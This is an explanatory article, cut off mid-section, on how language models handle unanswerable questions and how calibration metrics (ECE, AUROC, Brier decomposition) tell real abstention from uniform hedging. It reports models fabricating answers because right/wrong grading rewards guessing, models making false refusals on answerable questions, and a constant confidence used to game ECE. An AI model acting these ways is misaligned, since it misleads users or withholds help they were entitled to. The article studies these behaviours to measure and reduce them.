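# Calibrated abstention and uniform hedging in language models on unanswerable questions

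## What is the difference between knowing when not to answer and hedging on everything?

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. When a question has no answer, or none that anyone could give from the information supplied, they often answer anyway, with a date, name or dose that has no basis. Researchers usually call this hallucination, a word that also covers other errors, and developers have put a lot of work into training models not to do it. A model that invents less after such training may have learned to decline the questions it can't answer, or it may have learned to sound doubtful about everything.

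*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study of when models decline to answer, includes the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give, which can't be answered without the dog's weight. If another owner asks the same question but adds that the dog weighs 10 kg, the answer is 50 mg.

Three imagined models would handle the two questions differently. The fabricating model answers "50 mg" to both owners, without qualification. The hedging model answers both with "probably about 50 mg, but I can't be sure." The selective model responds with a request for the weight if it is missing, and answers "50 mg" if it is given.

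A flat "50 mg" for a dog of unknown weight is a *fabrication*, a specific answer given as fact without any basis. It is a fabrication even if the dose happens to be right for that dog. Asking for the weight is *abstention*, which means declining to give a direct answer, with or without saying why. *Hedging* means giving an answer together with an expression of doubt. *Uniform hedging*, also called blanket hedging, means expressing the same doubt whether the answer is right or wrong. A model that does this doesn't strictly fabricate, since it doesn't present the invented dose as fact. But it expresses the same doubt about the invented dose as about the calculated one, so the doubt is of no use to either owner. A model that sent both owners back to the vet would also avoid fabrication, but it would make a *false refusal*, which means abstaining on a question it could have answered correctly.

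Real models fall between these extremes. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), for example, reports hedges on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Researchers also distinguish abstention from hedging in different ways. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that refrains from answering directly as abstention, and their examples include voicing uncertainty or adding caveats. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats abstention as a spectrum that includes "partial abstention", where a reply declines and then offers a guess anyway. Under definitions this wide, a grader could credit the hedging model with abstaining on the question about the dog of unknown weight, and it would look as careful there as the selective model. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) defines a hallucination as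 a *confident* error, so a wrong answer with suitable doubt attached doesn't count as one. But the doubt must match the model's own uncertainty, and uniform hedging fails that requirement.

### Questions without answers, and answers a model lacks

A question can lack a correct direct answer for several reasons. Sometimes nobody can know the answer, such as how many sparrows were alive on the day Julius Caesar died, and no further detail from the user would help. An underspecified question, like the one about the dog, becomes answerable once someone supplies the missing facts or clarifies what the user meant, for example which war they had in mind when they asked when "the war" ended. Other questions rest on a false premise. If a user asks what year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, a good reply points out that he never won a second one.

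Sometimes a user asks a model to answer from a supplied text that doesn't contain the answer, though the fact may be well known elsewhere. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a document that omits the date a user wants but gives the location. A model can abstain on the date alone and still give the location, which tells the user more than refusing the whole question would.

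Researchers can make unanswerable questions by deleting facts from answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with mathematics and science problems that give some facts before the final question, and kept the originals for comparison. A model that declines to answer both versions of a problem has shown no ability to tell them apart.

None of this covers questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. For example, a census table may record a village's population in 1911, but the model may not have learned it. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, call this *model uncertainty* and distinguish it from *data uncertainty*, where the question itself is ambiguous or incomplete. They separate the two because an incomplete question calls for asking the user to clarify, while a gap in the model's knowledge calls for a web search or some other tool. The 18 models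 they tested often confused the two.

An unanswerable question is unanswerable for every model, but the questions beyond a model's ability vary from one model to the next. Ren and colleagues therefore count a question as a case of model uncertainty only after the model under test has failed it. Whether a refusal is false also depends on the model. Declining an olympiad problem may be sensible for a small model and a false refusal for a large one, even if the two replies are identical.

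### Refusals on safety grounds

Models also decline requests because an answer could do harm. Wen and colleagues fit all the grounds for abstaining into one rule. For a question x and a draft response y, the system scores whether the question can be answered, a(x), how confident the model is in the response, c(x, y), and how well the exchange accords with human values, h(x, y). It abstains if any score falls below a threshold that the designer has set:

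a(x) < A, or c(x, y) < C, or h(x, y) < H.

The values score does not depend on whether the answer would be correct. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may well know the chemistry, so its refusal is not evidence that it can recognise the limits of its knowledge. A study of fabrication therefore has to count such refusals separately.

Knowledge refusals and safety refusals overlap inside the model, even when they are counted separately. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One template asks how to find a person's phone number. In the knowledge version the person doesn't exist, in the safety version the person is real and the number is sensitive, and each version has a harmless twin that the model should answer. The researchers measured how a model's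 internal activity shifted between each refused prompt and its twin. The knowledge and safety shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation). A classifier fitted only to safety refusals separated knowledge refusals from their twins with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier fitted only to knowledge refusals separated safety refusals from their twins with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above chance.

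These figures describe clean cases, since the researchers kept only sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended. But the overlap also matters in practice. When they trained models to refuse first on safety grounds and then on knowledge grounds, the models lost considerable general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Training in the opposite order avoided most of these losses.

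### Training after pretraining

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the text of a very large collection of documents. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that this stage would produce false statements even if every document were accurate. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

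Developers then fine-tune the model, usually starting with *supervised fine-tuning*. The model trains on example questions with good replies, which adjusts its internal numbers so that similar replies become more likely. To teach abstention, developers add examples in which the reply is "I don't know". Choosing questions for these examples is difficult because the right ones depend on what this particular model can answer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes a procedure in which developers ask the model a simple question several times in different wordings, and attach "I don't know" to the question if the model doesn't reliably answer it correctly. Wen and colleagues found that this sort of training increases abstention but can also cause false refusals, and that studies disagree about whether the skill carries over to new subjects.

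*Reinforcement learning* usually comes next. The model writes a response without an example to copy, a scoring procedure gives the response a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer, or from an automatic check against a known answer. The procedure ordinarily scores only the response, not the process inside the model that produced it, so an "I don't know" that depends on the weight being missing earns the same reward as one produced out of habit.

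*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues from how language models are built that abstention can only be a habit, a verbal pattern set off by familiar cues, and that nothing inside the model corresponds to not knowing. Measurements by Son and colleagues seem to conflict with this claim. In the upper layers of their models, knowledge refusals lined up with internal features related to uncertainty and knowledge, while safety refusals lined up with features related to safety and policy. Still, a model could have such features and use them poorly on questions unlike those in its training, so abstention could depend partly on habit even if it isn't only habit.

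### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, who work mostly at OpenAI, compare models to students in an exam. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They also give 0 for "I don't know". Take a model whose best guess has a 10% chance of being right. The expected score for guessing is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1,

and the score for abstaining is 0. Over 1,000 such questions the guesser collects about 100 points and makes about 900 false statements, which cost it nothing. The conclusion doesn't depend on the 10%. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the paper, the example is a guess at a stranger's birthday, with a chance of 1 in 365, and even that beats a certain zero.

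The formal result is that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The proof assumes that the grader accepts at least one answer, so some answer has a nonzero chance of scoring while abstention has none. That assumption fails for a truly unanswerable question. If every specific answer scores 0, a guess ties with "I don't know", and the pressure to fabricate has to come from a habit of guessing that was rewarded on other questions. The incentive is reversed on some items in BBQ, a test of social bias, where "unknown" is the correct option and a guess scores lower.

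Tests like that are rare among those developers advertise. Of ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its instructions may rate an "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Benchmark scores influence which models and methods developers keep, even though they aren't training rewards. Reinforcement learning that only checks answers against a key directly creates the same incentive to guess.

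A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The 2025 version had already proposed telling the model how a test penalises errors. The revision names such tests "open rubric" evaluations, recasts the penalty as an equivalent credit for abstaining, and adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one experiment, four models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. The change would therefore lower the model's score on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

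The revision also compares two smaller OpenAI models under ordinary grading:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. The researchers then told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining, and its right answers rose to 21.8% and its wrong answers to 76.7%. If the answers it had already been giving stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, against 43% of its earlier answers, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

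That inference is possible only because someone made the model answer the questions it had declined, a step that reports usually leave out. Suppose that a developer starts penalising wrong answers, tests the model on 100 unanswerable questions, and finds that fabrications have dropped from 80 to 20. The model could have learned to recognise most unanswerable questions, or it could have learned to express the same doubt in four out of five replies, whatever the question. A drop in fabrications on a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions doesn't show which of these it learned.

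## How does AUROC separate tracking of correctness from uniform hedging?

To check whether a model's doubt goes with its errors, researchers first need to measure the doubt. They use *confidence*, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely an answer is to be correct. Some researchers ask the model to state it, as in "70% sure". Others compute it from the model's outputs, for instance by asking the same question several times and counting how often the model gives the same answer. Confidence applies to one specific answer, whereas *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves *uncertainty* for the spread of a model's beliefs over all possible answers.

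Suppose that three models answer the same ten questions. They all get the same six right and the same four wrong, and differ only in their confidence:

| Model | Questions 1–5 (four right) | Questions 6–10 (two right) |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| T | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| O | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Model H hedges uniformly. Model T's confidence partly tracks correctness, since it is higher on the five questions with more right answers. Model O ranks the two groups in the same order as T but is far too confident about both.

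### A constant confidence can be perfectly calibrated

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with larger bins counting for more. If there are N answers in total and n_b of them in bin b, then

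ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better. Half of Model O's answers have a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.19. The other half have a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.50. Its ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.345. Model T has no gap in either group, so its ECE is 0. Model H's answers all fall in one bin, with a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.6, so its ECE is also 0.

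The same thing happens at any level of accuracy. If a model gets a share *a* of the questions right and gives every answer the confidence *a*, there is only one bin, and its gap is |a − a| = 0. *JUCAL* (2026) describes replacing each answer's confidence with the model's overall accuracy as a way to cheat on ECE, since this makes calibration perfect but removes all information about individual answers. Weather forecasters have long known this problem. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

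A model that always gives the same confidence is calibrated only for questions of the same average difficulty. Model H's constant 0.6 has a perfect ECE of 0 on a test where it gets 60% right, but on an easier test where it got 90% right, its ECE would be 0.3. Changing the mix of questions can therefore expose a constant, but a single ECE from one test can't. Hu and colleagues want calibration metrics to become standard in benchmark reports, though they also consider ECE too narrow.

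### Comparing every right answer with every wrong one

*Discrimination* is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures it by pairing every right answer with every wrong answer. A pair is a win if the right answer has the higher confidence, and a tie counts as half a win. With R right answers and W wrong ones,

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (R × W).

The ten questions give 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. For Model T they come out as follows:

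| | 1 wrong answer at 0.8 | 3 wrong answers at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **4 right answers at 0.8** | 4 ties | 12 wins |
| **2 right answers at 0.4** | 2 losses | 6 ties |

That makes 12 wins and 10 ties, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 17/24, or about 0.71. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 71% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. For Model H, all 24 pairs are ties, so AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5, the same as random guessing. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0 means the reverse.

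AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as a user lowers the confidence needed to accept an answer. At a threshold of 0.8, a user of Model T accepts four of the six right answers and one of the four wrong ones. At 0.4, the user accepts all ten. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.71 under the curve, the same number as the pair count.

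Measures that depend only on which answers a user accepts can favour a scorer that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares several methods with a scorer that calls every answer correct. One of its measures is F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted. The scorer that accepted everything had an AUROC of 0.50 but an F1 of 0.89, because 81% of the answers were right. The method with the best AUROC, 0.88, had an F1 of only 0.84.

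AUROC also works for doubts in words, if researchers treat answers with a hedge as low confidence and answers without one as high. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, gives a formula for signals with two levels, which for hedges amounts to

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of wrong answers with a hedge − share of right answers with a hedge).

The hedging rates in *Wrong with Confidence*, 24.7% for wrong answers and 11.1% for right ones, give an AUROC of about 0.57. A model that hedged on every answer would get 0.5. So would one that never hedged, and one that hedged at random, as Cacioli points out. An AUROC of 0.5 shows that hedging doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the average confidence shows whether the model hedges on everything or nothing.

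On a test with only unanswerable questions, no specific answer is right, so there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare and AUROC is undefined. A developer has to add answerable questions before computing it. Some studies use AUROC to measure how well a score separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which is different from how well it separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

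### Lowering every confidence by the same amount

If Model T lowers all its confidences by 0.3, to 0.5 and 0.1, every pair keeps its order, so there are still 12 wins, 10 ties and 2 losses, and AUROC is still 0.71. But the model now gives 50% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time and 10% to answers that are right 40% of the time, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.3. An app that shows only answers with a confidence of at least 0.6 would show five of Model T's answers before the shift, four of them right, and none after it.

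Uniform hedging has two forms. A model can give every answer the same confidence, which brings AUROC to 0.5, though ECE may still be 0. It can also lower its confidence in every answer by the same amount, which leaves AUROC unchanged but raises ECE unless the model was overconfident to begin with. Researchers need both measures because neither reliably detects both forms.

Shifts in the other direction, towards too much confidence, are easy to find. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on specialty exam questions and case descriptions. Microsoft-Decision-1 resembled Model O, with a respectable AUROC of 0.811 but an ECE of 0.331. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats AUROC's insensitivity to scale as an advantage, since the confidence levels models state are often too high or too low even when their order is informative.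 That makes sense for studying whether stated confidence carries information about correctness, but it is less helpful to a user who takes "10% sure" at face value.

Shifted confidence scores are also easier to correct than constant ones. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasting, note that statistical correction can always fix a forecast's calibration but can't improve its ability to separate one situation from another. Anyone with enough graded answers from the shifted Model T could learn to read 0.5 as 0.8 and 0.1 as 0.4. Model H gives every answer the same score, so no such correction could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

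Ghinassi, Nguyen Gia La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, recalibrated confidence estimates for models that take in sound and images as well as text. They used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the old confidences to new ones on a separate set of graded answers. This cut one method's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.63 to 0.01 but left discrimination unchanged, because the new confidences rank the answers in the same order. They warn that a near-constant confidence equal to the average accuracy would also have a very low ECE.

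Choosing a method by AUROC or ECE alone can make the other worse. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) compared more than ten ways of estimating confidence on 347,496 pieces of written reasoning from six models. The best AUROC, 0.672, and the best ECE, 0.148, came from different methods. In early trials, tuning for AUROC alone often produced very poor calibration, so they tuned for a weighted score instead, 0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE). Model H, which has no discrimination, would score 0.70 on this measure, slightly above Model O's 0.69. The researchers guarded against this by also requiring each method to identify at least half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones at its best threshold, which a constant confidence score can't do.

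### Splitting the Brier score

The *Brier score* responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between confidence p and outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)².

A lower Brier score is better. Each of Model H's six right answers adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each of its four wrong ones adds 0.6² = 0.36, so its score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.20 for Model T.

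In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts. Suppose the model uses several confidence levels, with n_k answers at level p_k, of which a share a_k are right, and that its overall accuracy is ā. Then

Brier = calibration error − discrimination + base rate term,

where

calibration error = Σ (n_k / N) × (a_k − p_k)²,

discrimination = Σ (n_k / N) × (a_k − ā)²,

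base rate term = ā × (1 − ā).

Meteorologists call these parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty. For the example they are:

| Model | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| T | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| T lowered by 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| O | 0.143 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.343 |

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the three parts by comparing a forecast with a corrected version, in which each confidence level is replaced by the accuracy observed at that level, and with a constant equal to the overall accuracy. For the lowered version of Model T, the corrected version is the original Model T and the constant is Model H. The lowered version's calibration error is its Brier score minus that of the corrected version, 0.29 − 0.20 = 0.09. Its discrimination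 is the constant's Brier score minus that of the corrected version, 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04.

A Brier score without this breakdown can mislead. The lowered Model T scores worse than Model H, 0.29 against 0.24, although only Model T's confidence carries information about correctness. The base rate term can also outweigh the others. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09, less than half of Model T's, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare between models, or between stages of training, if accuracy differs.

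Murphy's discrimination term is also the same whether higher confidence goes with more correct answers or fewer. If Model T swapped its two confidence levels, giving 0.4 to the better group and 0.8 to the worse one, the term would still be 0.04, but AUROC would drop to 7/24, or 0.29. Ghinassi and colleagues found such a reversal when a Gemini model answered questions about audio, where answers it repeated more often were less likely to be right.

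Researchers often sort confidences into bins before computing the three parts, which can hide discrimination. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the parts add up to the Brier score only if confidence doesn't vary within a bin. For example, a bin from 0.9 to 1 holds all of Model O's answers, so the discrimination term falls to 0 and the parts add up to 0.36 instead of 0.34.

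### Reading results before and after training

A change in one measure can have several explanations, so a study of training should report average confidence, ECE, AUROC and accuracy together. Common combinations are:

| Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Less overconfidence, but no better separation of right from wrong (O to T) |
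| Falls | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | Uniform hedging by a shift (T to T lowered by 0.3) |
| Falls | Falls | Falls towards 0.5 | Unchanged | Uniform hedging by a constant (O to H) |
| Unchanged | Unchanged or falls | Rises | Unchanged | Confidence tracks correctness better (H to T) |
| Any change | Any change | Rises | Falls | Unclear, since a model can gain AUROC by giving up accuracy |

ECE falls whether Model O turns into Model T or Model H, so a developer who reports only that training improved calibration hasn't ruled out uniform hedging.

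*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows why ECE and AUROC should be read together. The researchers trained a Qwen model in several ways and tested it on four sets of questions. Its average accuracy stayed near 33% throughout. Rewarding Doubt, a method that trains the model to state its confidence, lowered average ECE from 0.259 to 0.122 but also lowered AUROC from 0.788 to 0.760. The researchers' own method lowered ECE to 0.111 and raised AUROC to 0.868. The comparison between the untrained model and Rewarding Doubt is less clean, because the researchers used stated confidence for Rewarding Doubt but computed confidence from the agreement between repeated answers for the untrained model and their own method. Some of the drop in AUROC may come from this difference.

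Plotting the confidences of right and wrong answers separately shows the difference more directly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) does this for three Qwen models of different sizes. Before training, the two distributions overlapped heavily. After training, confidence had moved towards 1 on right answers and towards 0 on wrong ones, whereas a uniform shift would have moved both distributions the same way. AUROC had risen to about 0.75 in all three models.

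### When almost every answer has the same confidence

Models tend to use only a few distinct values when they state their confidence. In the classification tasks of *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), stated confidence took a median of six distinct values, and the most common value accounted for a median of 58% of cases. Cases with the same value are tied, and ties pull AUROC towards 0.5.

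In the extreme case, a model gives nearly every answer the same high confidence. In April 2026, Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models from several developers 524 trivia questions and told them to give a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, the models gave 91.7% of their answers a confidence of 95% or more, and two models never went below 50%. AUROC still ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, which looks like weak but real discrimination. Cacioli attributes this discrimination to the few answers with confidence below 95%, which made up 3% to 13% of the total in six of the seven models.

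A few low-confidence answers can raise AUROC above 0.5 even when a model gives the same confidence to almost all its answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. It gives 95% confidence to 90 of its answers and low confidence to the other ten, nine of which are wrong. Its AUROC is about 0.60. The low confidence is informative, but the 95% confidence doesn't help a user tell the 59 right answers from the 31 wrong ones that share it. AUROC alone doesn't show that the useful signal comes from only a tenth of the answers.

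The April study used one short prompt and always took each model's most probable reply, so it shows the models' default behavior, not what they could do with better prompting. Questions that more of the models got right tended to receive higher confidence on average, so the confidence scores contained some information about which questions were easier. Replacing the numerical scores with ten verbal categories didn't make this information clearer. With that prompt, five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right, apparently because it disrupted their answering.

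Cacioli also screened the seven models for any connection between confidence and correctness, and all of them failed. This result is weaker evidence than the raw figures, because the screen splits confidence into high and low at 50%, and in November 2026 Cacioli withdrew the earlier validation that the study had cited for it. *Screen Before You Interpret*, the November paper, applies a corrected screen to 33 models on a general knowledge test. With the split at 50%, 24 of them failed, but with the split between 90% and 95%, 28 or 29 passed. The median model gave 91% of its answers a confidence of 90% or more, yet the average AUROC was 0.697, and the best was 0.806. Many models therefore report confidence mostly near the top of the scale but still rank their answers usefully within that range. Gemma 3 1B was an exception, with a confidence of exactly 100% on 96% of questions and an AUROC of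 0.498.

Ties also complicate comparisons between methods. *B-CARE* (2026) describes a score with only seven possible values, for finding mistakes in judgements of what position a text takes. On 800 examples about COVID, another score with about 790 distinct values had an AUROC 0.094 to 0.097 higher. Using that score only to break B-CARE's ties raised B-CARE's AUROC to between 0.77 and 0.79. A method can therefore have a lower AUROC partly because its scale is coarse. Other measures can favour coarse scales. According to *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), some programs that plot accuracy against coverage, the share of questions answered, split groups of tied answers as if they were ranked, which makes models that use few confidence levels look better than they are. The standard AUROC function handles ties correctly.

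### Mixing easy and hard questions

A test designer can raise Model H's AUROC by adding easy questions. If the designer adds ten simple sums and Model H gets them all right with a confidence of 0.99, the test has 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, which make 64 right-wrong pairs. The 24 original pairs are still ties, but the 40 new pairs are all wins. AUROC rises from 0.5 to (40 + 12) / 64 = 0.81, even though the model still expresses the same doubt on all ten original questions.

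Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for separating the two sources:

pooled AUROC = w × AUROC within groups + (1 − w) × AUROC between groups,

where w is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same group. In the example w is 24/64, the AUROC within groups is 0.5 and the AUROC between them is 1, which gives 0.81 again.

Pooling questions of different difficulty can change which method has the higher AUROC. Ghinassi and colleagues used a test with four parts that differed greatly in difficulty. When the model MiniCPM rated its own answers, the pooled AUROC was 0.698, compared with 0.650 for the researchers' own method. Averaging the AUROCs of the four parts instead gave 0.656 for MiniCPM's ratings and 0.660 for the researchers' method. Most of MiniCPM's lead in the pooled score came from higher confidence on the easier parts.

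The strictest version of the check compares a model's attempts at the same question. In the reasoning problems of *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), 99% of the pairs of one right and one wrong attempt came from different questions. One confidence measure had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but only 0.583 on pairs from the same question. Bulut rebuilt a published method that uses a model's internal activity after only four tokens (word fragments) of reasoning to predict whether an attempt will succeed. Its AUROC was 0.849 pooled and 0.496 within problems. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports the limiting case, a predictor based on the difficulty of each task, with no information about the attempt. Its AUROC was 0.945 pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks.

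How much this matters depends on how the confidence is used. A model deciding whether to answer a question can reasonably consider how hard questions of that kind are, so a good AUROC across different questions is useful. It doesn't show that the model can notice when a particular attempt has gone wrong. And if the user can already tell the groups apart, such as sums and obscure history, a high pooled AUROC may add little to what the user knew.

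### Few errors and missing answers

AUROC depends on how many answers are right and how many are wrong, as well as on the number of questions. If one of Model T's right answers at 0.8 were wrong, its AUROC would be 0.60 instead of 0.71. If its one wrong answer at 0.8 were right, its AUROC would be 0.86. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, the uncertainty intervals for 164 answers were too wide to rank the methods, and about eight times as wide as those for 10,541 answers.

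Accurate models make the problem worse because they produce few errors. The rheumatology study reports AUROC only if there are at least five right and five wrong answers, a minimum that the ten-question example would not meet. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made too few mistakes on one of the study's exams to qualify. Cacioli calculates that a model has to make between 35 and 139 errors, depending on how many come with high confidence, before the screen can establish that the model is confident about nearly everything. Of 20 models that answered 452 questions, ten made fewer than 35 errors.

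Small samples also inflate ECE, because even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy on a few questions will rarely match its confidence exactly. If Model H's true chance of being right is 0.6 on every question, its ECE on ten questions will average about 0.12. *TypedBench* (2026) therefore compares each model's ECE with the value that a perfectly calibrated model would get from the same confidences. The number of bins also affects ECE. *TypedBench* uses 15, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses 10 and *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) uses 20.

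Replies without an answer need separate treatment because they can't be marked right or wrong. In an earlier version of Cacioli's paper, DeepSeek-R1 declined 71 of 72 questions in one part of the test, and the software recorded these replies as wrong answers given with high confidence. As a result, the model seemed most confident when it was wrong. That pattern disappeared once Cacioli excluded the declined questions.

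Leaving out declined questions causes a problem when training has taught a model to abstain. Suppose Model T learns to decline questions 6 to 10, where its confidence was 0.4. It still answers the first five, all at 0.8, and gets four right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 80%, though it loses two right answers. But because its remaining confidences are all equal, its AUROC drops from 0.71 to 0.5, as if it had started hedging uniformly. To compare AUROC before and after such training, researchers have to make the model answer the questions it would now decline, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

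## Is doubting an answer the same as seeing that a question has none?

The right dose for a dog of unknown weight can't be determined, so a model that answers "50 mg" has failed to notice that the question has no answer, rather than made an arithmetic mistake. A model could therefore be good at recognising its own mistakes and still not recognise unanswerable questions. AUROC for correctness doesn't measure this ability, since it is undefined on questions that have no right answer.

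Researchers need a second AUROC, which measures how often an answerable question scores higher than an unanswerable one when the two are paired. The score may be the model's confidence in its answer, its reply when asked whether the question has an answer, or a measurement of its internal activity.

A model can score above chance on one AUROC and at chance on the other. Model T from the previous section gave five answers a confidence of 0.8 and five a confidence of 0.4. If it also invents answers to ten unanswerable questions, five at 0.8 and five at 0.4, its AUROC for correctness on the answerable questions stays at 0.71, but its AUROC for answerability is 0.5. Model H gave all ten answers 0.6. If it gives 0.1 to its answers to the unanswerable questions, its AUROC for answerability is 1, but its AUROC for correctness is still 0.5. Counting those invented answers as ordinary wrong answers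 gives Model H an AUROC of 0.86 over all 20 questions. As with the easy sums, pooling hides the fact that its confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers on the answerable questions.

### Why a test needs answerable questions too

A model can easily raise its abstention rate on unanswerable questions by abstaining more often on all questions. In *VisionTrap* (2025), a test of models that answer questions about images, LLaVA correctly identified 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, the best result of any model, because it labelled almost every question unanswerable.

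In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested models on 2,900 multiple-choice questions. They made half of them unanswerable by replacing the correct option with a plausible wrong one, and every question also offered "I don't know/None of the above". On questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, a prompt that warned of the consequences of wrong answers raised Mistral 7B's abstention on unanswerable questions from 3.5% to 35.5%. But its abstention rate over both halves was 31%, so it also abstained on about 26.5% of the answerable questions. With the same prompt, GPT-4 Turbo abstained on 50.8% of the unanswerable questions and about 17% of the answerable ones. The gap between these two rates, 9 percentage points for Mistral and 34 for GPT-4 Turbo, is a better measure of how well each model tells the questions apart than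 its abstention rate alone.

### Confidence tracks correctness better than answerability

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) measured both abilities on the same questions. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters each answered 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset, except for one model that answered 120 of each. Wagner then sorted the questions into three classes: answerable questions the model got right, answerable questions it got wrong, and unanswerable questions.

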